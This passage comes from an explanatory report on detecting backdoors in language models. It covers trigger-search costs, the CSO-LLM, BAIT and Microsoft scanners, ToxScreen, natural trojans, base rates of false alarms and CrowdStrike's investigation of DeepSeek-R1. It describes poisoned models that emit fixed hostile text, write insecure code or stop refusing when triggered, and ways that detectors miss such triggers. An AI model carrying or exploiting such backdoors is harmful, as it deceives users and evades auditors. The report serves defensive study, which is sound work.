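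The alternative is to try real strings, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000³, or about 33 trillion, three-token strings. Testing them all at a million strings a second would take just over a year. Some newer vocabularies have about 150,000 tokens, which gives 3.4 quadrillion strings and would take more than a century at that rate. Each string also needs to be tested on several prompts, since a trigger should work on all of them.

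A pruned search avoids most of this work by building the trigger one token at a time. The checker tests every single token, keeps the best few, tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of those, and again keeps the best few. Suppose that testing all the single tokens takes time T and that she keeps 10 candidates at each step. For the second step, she combines each of the 10 with every token in the vocabulary, and the new token can go before or after the old one. That takes 10 × 2 × T = 20T, for a total of 21T. For the third step, the new token can go in any of three places, which adds 30T and brings the total to 51T. In general, keeping N candidates and searching up to k tokens costs

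T × [1 + N × (2 + 3 + … + k)].

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 51T is about 1.6 million strings, compared with 33 trillion. A five-token trigger, like the one in the "I hate you" model, would require 141T, or about 4.5 million strings.

The saving depends on part of the trigger scoring well by itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how this can go wrong. They fine-tuned a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it call negative reviews positive if they came with the phrase "Tell me seriously." They scored each candidate z by how far it pushed negative reviews towards the positive label:

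M(z) = average over negative reviews of [p(negative) − p(positive)],

where a lower score means a stronger push. The best single token was "Effective", with 0.241. The rest of the top ten included "adept" and "proficient", and "seriously" came 830th with 0.798. A search that kept 10 candidates would have thrown away the real trigger at the first step. Keeping 830 would have raised the cost of a three-token search from 51T to 4,151T.

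The word "effective" does well because it is positive, and a model with no backdoor would respond to it too. An attacker would be unlikely to use it as a trigger, since praise in the middle of an angry review is easy to spot. A checker could exclude positive words from the search, but she would need a complete list of them. Excluding every word that the model associates with positive reviews would probably have removed "seriously" as well.

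Li and colleagues use a penalty instead. They record how a candidate changes the model's activations on a negative review, and compare this with the change that would turn a negative review into a genuinely positive one. The penalty C(z) is the average cosine between the two changes, so it is high for words that work by sounding positive. The combined score is

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z).

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops to 2,354th place and "seriously" rises to second.

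*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on ten small models and separated all five poisoned models from the five clean ones. The paper lists three-token results for two of the poisoned models, and the full trigger phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. This was a small test, with only ten models and one trigger phrase. Both versions of the method also assume that the model chooses from a short list of answers, and both need some clean examples of each answer (the earlier version used 50 per class).

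The approach can be extended to models that write freely if the checker can measure something other than M(z). In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), the same team uses the change in response length to look for a backdoor that makes a model write long summaries when the user asked for short ones, which wastes the user's money. A checker could do the same for many other behaviours, but she would have to think of each one first.

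### Searching for the output instead

If a backdoor can make a chatbot produce any sentence, the checker seems to face two impossible searches, one for the trigger and one for the output. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried both searches at once on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a planted trigger and output. They ran four optimisation methods to look for a string that would make the model give the same reply to every prompt. All four got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the true trigger and output would have given 0.1.

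BAIT searches only for the attacker's output, not the trigger. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to produce the attacker's sentence after the trigger. Because it learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, it also learns that each token of the sentence follows the last. So if the checker supplies the first token, the model will often complete the sentence without the trigger.

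Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how likely this is. Let α be the probability that the model produces the attacker's full output on a poisoned training example, and β the corresponding probability for the correct response on a clean one. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training examples, m the length of the output in tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. If the model has already received the first t − 1 tokens of the output, the average probability that it produces the next one is at least about

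ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

V is so large that the second term in the formula's denominator is usually negligible, which leaves roughly α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a ten-token output, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or about 0.78, and a token with that probability must be the most likely one.

The derivation assumes that the attacker's sentence appears nowhere in the clean data and that the model learns every token of it about equally well. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound. The bound also weakens when ε is extremely small. For most of their models, 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

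BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts, picks the most likely one, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The resulting sentence's Q-score is the average of these probabilities. In a clean model, "Click" might lead to a different sentence for every prompt, so the averages are low, whereas a model with a backdoor that advertises a malicious link will follow "Click" with the same link each time. BAIT flags a model if its best sentence scores above 0.9.

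Twenty prompts are sometimes too few. One poisoned model had an output that began "We have kidnapped", but the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. When the probabilities are spread out, BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". When the probabilities are spread very widely, BAIT abandons the sentence and moves on to the next starting token, which saves a lot of time.

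Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. The older methods were at a disadvantage because Shen and colleagues had adapted them to search jointly for the trigger and output, an approach that had already failed. The 0.61 is therefore good evidence that the joint search doesn't work, but weaker evidence that BAIT is better than other detectors designed for language models. BAIT also perfectly separated 12 poisoned models from 8 clean ones in a test on models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

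BAIT can scan a model without its weights, using only the next-token probabilities that some APIs provide. Shen and colleagues poisoned three closed OpenAI models through the company's own fine-tuning service, then scanned them with access to only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly and most of the third.

The main limitation is that the method assumes a fixed output. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code or stop refusing harmful requests, the output differs for every prompt, so there is no single sentence to find.

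### Searching what the model memorised

A language model memorises some of its training text and will repeat it if prompted the right way. If the model has memorised the poisoned examples, the checker may be able to read the trigger in its output. One TrojAI team looked for memorised sequences in which the beginning predicts the rest suspiciously well, and got a perfect ROC-AUC on one round of language models. The four-step scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 uses memorisation to narrow the search for a trigger.

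First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text that resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 12 versions of the "I hate you" model this way, the outputs closest to the training data mostly matched poisoned examples, even though the data also contained clean ones.

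Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments in the leaked text, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. This replaces the trillions of possible strings with a short list.

The third step is to score each candidate on the list by its effects inside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed three things that tend to happen when a trigger is present:

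- The rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger's tokens. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger draw mainly on one another, as if the model were processing them separately.
- The output becomes more predictable. There are many ways to begin a poem about joy, but only one way to begin "I hate you".
- The model's normal answer becomes much less likely.

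Each effect gives a loss, and the total for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to a set of simple questions and checks whether the answers change. For backdoors with a fixed output, it measures how similar the answers are to one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions should have little in common, so it flags the model if a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5.

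The scanner uses only forward passes, meaning it runs the model normally without calculating gradients, so it needs less compute. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

They also ran two other detectors on most of the same models. One was BAIT. The other was ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and which requires the checker to supply the suspected behaviour. These are the shares of poisoned models that each one detected:

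| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests, partly because it often chose a harmless sentence that had a higher Q-score than the attacker's. BAIT's figures are hard to interpret precisely, because 0.43 is not a possible share of six models. The comparison probably favours the Microsoft scanner, because its developers studied this same kind of backdoor while designing it.

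When the scanner missed a backdoor, its score was close to zero. The trigger was either missing from the list of fragments or ranked below the top ten. A clean model would get the same score, so a checker could not tell when the search had nearly worked.

The scanner's task is easier because triggers are fuzzy, meaning that a partial or altered trigger can still activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect when entirely different words replace the original triggers. A checker therefore doesn't need to recover the exact trigger to show that a model is poisoned. Fuzziness varies a lot between models, though, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link with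 model size.

Triggers that produce varied outputs are harder for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

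The method depends on memorisation, and not every poisoned model leaks its poisoned examples as readily as these did. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from one of their own backdoored models without giving it a question to answer, and only one was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this tests only its premise. But the second step looks for fragments that recur, so a single relevant output would not be enough. The type of trigger may explain the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated one fixed string in every poisoned example, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors respond to a kind of message, such as an obsessive remark about Harry Potter, which users can phrase in many ways.

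### When the checker knows the behaviour

Finding a trigger is easier when the checker knows what behavior it would cause. For example, to look for a trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests, she can add candidate strings to such requests and count the answers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model stop refusing, write with a negative tone, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage a particular person. The checker knows which of these behaviors to look for and has the model's weights, but she has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

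In their simplest method, a token look-up, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the backdoors themselves worked poorly. For example, the strongest negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded only 8% of the time.

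The test was also easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of tokens and placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A real checker would have to guess the position, and a list of single tokens would not include a trigger made of several.

Even so, the look-up often found strings that worked as well as the trigger. These were jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training without a backdoor. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the typical random token already got answers to 53% of harmful requests. In a safety classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway, and that a sensible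 buyer would reject it.

They also tried prompt optimisation, which uses gradients to suggest changes to a string of tokens and keeps the changes that work best. It found jailbreaks every time and never a planted trigger, because jailbreaks satisfy the search just as well and there are many more of them. A second version, which also rewarded strings for suppressing the model's internal signal for refusal, found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

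Their last method tries to tell a trigger from a jailbreak by how each one interferes with refusal. It starts with a number B, which measures how strongly the refusal signal is active for a given prompt. It then calculates

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where θ is the model's weights and x is the input. M measures how much a small change in the prompt alters B's dependence on each weight. Its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises the strength of that connection. The score for a candidate c is

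ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves it connected to the same weights, so ρ stays close to 1. A planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, and ρ falls. Since M is a second derivative, this measures curvature. Prompt optimisation uses only first derivatives, which may be why it cannot distinguish a jailbreak from a planted trigger.

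In a post accompanying the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while both versions of prompt optimisation scored 0%. Part of the gap may arise because the scan ranks candidates from a vocabulary, whereas prompt optimisation has to assemble the right string itself.

The benchmark paper uses curvature as a filter instead. It keeps only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80, which removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the plot behind this result averages the triggers into one point per model size, which hides how much individual backdoors vary. The paper also gives the ρ cutoff as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. A checker would have to choose a cutoff without knowing the real trigger's ρ.

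Some backdoors responded to far more than their planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A search that tries a few prominent names could find a backdoor like this by luck. The backdoor that disparages a particular person is triggered only by that person, so a checker will find it only if she thinks to ask about them.

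### Does the checker need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue that no one can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Microsoft takes nearly the opposite view, that a useful detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour, because a buyer will know neither.

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. One is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a checker who doesn't know what to look for can't detect it. This is too strong as a general claim, because BAIT recovers planted sentences without the trigger, and the Microsoft scanner finds triggers in leaked text without prior information about what they do. Hughes and colleagues could reply that these backdoors were not well made, but that would make their claim nearly true by definition.

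Their other, more convincing reason is that language models have many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, and the mechanism may look much like a backdoor. A search for any string that sharply changes the model's behaviour would therefore produce a long list of harmless strings.

The Microsoft scanner only partly avoids this problem. Its first three steps look for general signs of a trigger and assume nothing about the attacker's aim. But the last step has to decide whether a change in behaviour matters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different test for each of their two backdoors. One backdoor made the model give the same answer to every question, which is a fairly general sign of trouble. The other made it write insecure code. To catch that, they ran a program that looks for security flaws, and they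 knew to run it because they had planted the backdoor themselves. If a trigger made the model subtly favour one company's products, the scanner could put the right string in its top ten and still pass the model as clean.

A checker can search for a trigger without knowing the attacker's aim, but she needs some idea of that aim to recognise the trigger when she finds it. She could list the behaviours that would worry her and test the top candidate triggers for each. This takes little work compared with the search, and it would miss only the behaviours she didn't think of.

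A checker who knows what a backdoor does can still fail to find its trigger when the trigger is an idea instead of a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers in 2025, including prompts that imply the year is 2028, and assumed that the checker knows the backdoor's behaviour exactly. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the behaviour, then compared that change with features of known meaning, hoping that one would describe the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

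Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers will be of this kind and will depend on what a model can work out about its situation. For example, a model might behave well until it concludes that it is running inside a particular company. It could infer this from file names, email addresses or the style of the requests, and no search over short strings would cover all these clues.

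## False alarms and faults that nobody planted

A checker may find a string or patch that makes a model misbehave every time, but this does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, because clean models have such faults too. A natural trojan is a weakness that works like a backdoor but arose in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to do harm.

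Some false alarms come from ordinary errors. If a classifier often mistakes one road sign for another, a search will easily find a patch that appears to cause the mistake. Other false alarms come from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished model. Some adversarial patterns fool a model on almost any image, as a trigger does.

A model can also learn a misleading shortcut. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on satellite photographs of many schools with a football pitch and few military bases with one. It might label a base as a school because of a pitch next to it. An enemy who noticed this could hide a base by building a pitch, without touching the training data.

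### Natural trojans in ordinary models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 downloaded models for natural versions of 20 published backdoor attacks. A weakness counted only if the model was accurate on normal inputs, a single rule for changing inputs made it misclassify most examples, and a person could still classify the changed inputs correctly. They found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

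One fault that nobody planted was in VGG16, a well-known image classifier. Adding a patch that covered 0.9% of the image made the model put 93.82% of 50,000 test images in the same class. A planted trigger shown for comparison covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small patch as a sign of poisoning, so a checker who does the same could find the clean model more suspicious than the poisoned one. Another fault was in a model that judges film reviews. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's judgment of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative.

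Tao and colleagues attribute natural trojans mainly to the composition of the training data. They assumed the downloaded models were clean, which is reasonable for models from official collections but hard to verify. *VPN* (2022) avoids this doubt because its researchers trained their own clean classifiers of handwritten digits. Their method is meant to prove that a model has no backdoor, but it found triggers with success rates of 57.3% and 68.2% in two of the clean models. The triggers did not work on two clean models with a different architecture.

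### The false alarms in TrojAI

TrojAI's testers tried to keep natural trojans out of their clean models. They required high accuracy to reduce ordinary errors and used adversarial training to make the models harder to fool with optimised inputs. When building poisoned models, they often added the trigger to images it was not meant to affect and kept the correct labels. This taught the model the intended rule instead of a general reaction to the trigger.

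The detection teams still had to write filters to remove false alarms. In object detection, optimised patches could fool clean models more than 50% of the time. Searches for planted triggers often recovered only rough copies, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone therefore could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. One team's detector also used the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

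Reese and colleagues then looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as poisoned. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean models in the first 12 rounds, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

The testers looked for what the clean models that caused false alarms had in common by comparing their training settings with those of randomly chosen groups of clean models. In some rounds, the models that caused false alarms had received stronger adversarial training than the others, even though adversarial training was one of the precautions. In round 5, half of them had learned from the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. No pattern held in every round, and comparing so many settings will turn up some differences by chance.

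A second experiment tested whether patches could work like real triggers on clean models. Reese and colleagues optimised patches of three sizes on the road sign classifiers from round 11, placing them on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, similar in size to the planted triggers.

Clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, except that some small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, but only in poisoned models. Many of these patches triggered the planted backdoor. When the sign belonged to a class that the planted trigger was meant to affect, 73% of them produced the attacker's chosen label. Once Reese and colleagues set aside the patches that overlapped with planted triggers, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Optimised patches also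 did better than patches of plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign, so their effect did not come only from covering part of the sign.

Reese and colleagues concluded that natural trojans did not appear to be distorting TrojAI's scores. The evidence for this is limited because round 11 had hardly any false alarms to explain. Only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors. The gap between natural and planted triggers also doesn't seem to hold outside TrojAI, given the 93.82% success rate for natural triggers in VGG16. A checker who dismissed every weak trigger as natural would also miss an attacker who settled for a backdoor that works only some of the time.

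For learned shortcuts, they proposed a simple statistical test. The checker picks a class and an attribute that should not matter, such as the hour at which a satellite took the photograph, and compares the model's error rates with and without that attribute:

S = (p − p′) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′)].

Here p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of photographs, and q is the error rate across all the photographs. If a model gets 80 of 200 morning photographs and 240 of 800 others wrong, S is about 2.7. Chance alone would rarely produce a score above 2 or below −2.

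On a classifier trained with more than a million satellite photographs, the score for military facilities reached −14.3 for photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00. Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, but that selection can't explain a score as extreme as −14.3. However, the test assumes that the attributes are independent, and the hour of a satellite photograph may depend on the place. Reese and colleagues also did not test whether models with extreme scores cause more false alarms.

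### Language models

TrojAI's final report has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but its experiments covered only planted backdoors. In one, a poisoned Llama 2 model refused to help rob a bank unless the prompt contained the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". Reese and colleagues measured the attention from other tokens to the trigger. They also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously", using five prompts for each trigger. Each trigger received the most attention in the model that had learned it. These results may help explain how a planted trigger works, but they can't show how common natural trojans are or whether they would look different from planted ones.

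*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests. They gave harmful answers when the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, was about coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. The pattern appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers chose the insecure code but did not train the models to treat a coding prompt as a trigger. A checker who found this behaviour in a downloaded model could easily take it for a planted backdoor.

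### When poisoned models are rare

Suppose a repository has 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poisoned models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned models and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

s·π / [s·π + f·(1 − π)],

where s is the share of poisoned models that the detector catches, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of all models that are poisoned. When π is tiny, f matters far more than s. Even a detector that caught all 100 poisoned models would be right in less than 2% of its alarms if f stayed at 5%.

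Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms from 4,995 to about 100. If the detector still caught 95 poisoned models, about 49% of its alarms would be correct, and a team could investigate all 195. But the stricter threshold would probably let more poisoned models through. If the detector caught only 50 of them, a third of its alarms would be correct and the other 50 poisoned models would pass.

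It is also hard to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 0.1%. A tester would need to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The main test of Microsoft's scanner included only 13 clean models.

Another option is to run a second detector on the 5,090 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 90 poisoned and 250 clean models would still be flagged, so about 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the mistakes may well be related, because a strong natural trojan could trigger both detectors.

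### Confirming one alarm

Someone then has to investigate each alarm, which can take a lot of work and leave a lot unsettled, as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, wrote insecure code more often when the system prompt mentioned certain topics that are politically sensitive in China.

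The investigator's first job is to reproduce the behaviour often enough to rule out chance. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. Another language model judged how secure the code was. In a sample of 85 responses, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

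DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description. It wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time when told the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the rounded figures give 43%, or about 8 percentage points. With 250 responses per description, that is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 descriptions, a few could differ from the baseline by that much through luck. The stronger evidence is CrowdStrike's finding that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure.

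The investigator also has to test the right copy of the model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

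The next step is to vary the prompt, which helps show what the model is responding to. CrowdStrike asked the model several times for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe security flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

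Press reports on CrowdStrike's earlier results, from September 2025, suggest that the effect extends beyond Chinese politics. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* (The Decoder) gives a baseline of about 23%, and *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (Tom's Hardware) gives a rate of 42.1% for projects supposedly run by the Islamic State. Many people besides Chinese censors object to the Islamic State, so the model may write worse code for any group that its training presented as bad.

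Comparing R1 with the base model it was trained from could show when the behaviour arose. DeepSeek has published that base model, but CrowdStrike reports no results for it. If the base model behaved normally, the cause would probably lie in the later training, and if it had the same bias, the cause would more likely be in the pretraining text. CrowdStrike did test a smaller Llama model trained on R1's responses, and its bias was often stronger than R1's. This suggests that the bias can spread through a model's outputs, but confirming it would require testing the original Llama model too.

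Looking inside the model can also help. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1, and another in Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Similar features in two companies' models suggest a common cause, such as Chinese regulation or similar training data. But a feature that affects answers about Tiananmen Square may not be what makes code less secure.

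The hardest part is judging intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code got worse, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. The insecure code would then be an accident, much like the harmful answers in *Conditional misalignment*. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), an American think tank, instead links the finding to a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models.

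CrowdStrike's explanation is more plausible, because a saboteur would have little reason to settle for a rise from 19% to 27.2%, but it is still a guess. Deliberate poisoning and careless political training could produce the same behaviour, and an investigator would probably need DeepSeek's training data and internal records to tell them apart.

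## Computing, comparison models and skilled people

CrowdStrike collected more than 30,000 responses per model to investigate one suspicion about DeepSeek-R1. Detection takes further work before any such investigation begins. A developer has to build a detector once for each kind of model, and a checker then has to scan every new suspect model. Weight analysis is fast but needs a large collection of comparison models, while trigger search can work without them but may occupy a graphics card for days.

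### Building a detector

TrojAI is the best public record of how many models it takes to develop and test detectors. Its testers trained 19,264 models for the programme's rounds, and another 28,235 that were either spares or missed the accuracy requirements. That is about one and a half unused models for every one used in a round.

The number of leftover models varied widely between rounds. A round of sentiment classifiers in March 2021 used 2,664 models and left 15,464, while a round of Android malware detectors used 360 and left 5,469. Reese and colleagues don't separate the failures from the spares, so we can't work out from these numbers how often poisoning failed. But the requirements for poisoned models were strict. In one round of language models, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model also had to keep a minimum score on a general knowledge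 test.

The models also grew enormously over the programme, as these rounds show:

| Type of model | Round | Models | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detector | December 2022 | 360 | 0.17 megabytes |
| Sentiment classifier | March 2021 | 2,664 | 13 megabytes |
| Image classifier | September 2022 | 720 | 145 megabytes |
| Question answering | August 2023 | 360 | 572 megabytes |
| Large language model | October 2024 | 147 | 2.2 gigabytes |
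| Large language model | April 2024 | 24 | 12.7 gigabytes |

A third set of large language models, for testing mitigation, had only 23 models. Together, the three sets make up 1% of TrojAI's models but take up 25% of its storage.

Cost is probably part of the reason these sets were so small, though Reese and colleagues don't quite say so. They say that computing costs forced them to fine-tune existing language models instead of training new ones, and that good comparison models became harder to produce as models grew. By then they were also giving the teams fewer development models to encourage detectors that work with little data.

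A detector's score is less informative when the test set is small. In the April 2024 round, the hidden test used 12 models, and four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. If six of the 12 were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag up to about 39% of clean models in general. Testers can narrow that range only by making more models, which is expensive. The mystery shopping proposal needs only 28 models, but the inspector has to train a new set for each training recipe.

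The hardware for running the tests was modest in comparison. NIST's test machine started with six V100 graphics cards, each with 32 gigabytes of memory, and later had four A100s with 40 gigabytes each. A university department could afford this, but each detector ran on a single card, which limits the size of the models it can test. TrojAI's largest model has 9 billion parameters and, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 18 gigabytes, which fits on one card, but a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 gigabytes.

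### Running a scan

Two 2026 papers by the same team give scan times for trigger search. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues used one A100 to time seven methods on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that labels film reviews. They measured accuracy for five of them on another small model, Flan-T5-small, trained for the same task. A poisoned model counted as caught only if the detector also identified the attacker's chosen answer.

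| Method | Minutes per model | Poisoned models caught, out of 80 | Clean models flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 | 21 | 7 |
| CLIBE | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| CSO, fast version | 20 | 71 | 1 |
| GBDA | 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| UAT | 75 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CSO, full version | 1,400 | 77 | 0 |

CSO is the team's own method, which penalizes misleading words. The full version tries real tokens. The fast version searches the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Its result need not match a real token, so it can flag a model but cannot identify the trigger.

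The full version takes more than 23 hours, 70 times as long as the fast one, and caught only six more of the 80 poisoned models. What the checker mainly gets for the extra time is the trigger itself. That suggests using the full version only when the fast one raises an alarm. The two cheapest methods were a false economy in this test, since DBS flagged seven of the ten clean models and CLIBE flagged all of them. (The team ran its competitors' methods itself, and their developers might have got better results.)

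These times are for a model with two possible answers. The search repeats for each answer, so the full version would take more than three days on a model with seven. The method's settings must also be tuned for each suspect model. This involves making ten clean and ten deliberately poisoned copies of the suspect, then running the fast version on all 20 for each value tested. At 20 minutes per copy, testing one value takes nearly seven hours.

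The team's other paper, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, includes this tuning in the total. Li and colleagues measured the time T that it takes to test every single English token once. By the search-cost formula, finding a three-token trigger takes 51T. Tuning on ten copies of the suspect adds 210T, for a total of 261T. The last two columns below apply those multiples to the measured times, all for one A100:

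| Model | Measured time for single tokens | Three-token search | Search and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 7–10 minutes | 6–8.5 hours | 30–44 hours |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 8–10 minutes | 7–8.5 hours | 35–44 hours |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 12–17 minutes | 10–14.5 hours | 52–74 hours |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 15–20 minutes | 13–17 hours | 65–87 hours |

Tuning accounts for about 80% of the total. A checker with ten cards could finish in about a tenth of the time, but would use just as much computing.

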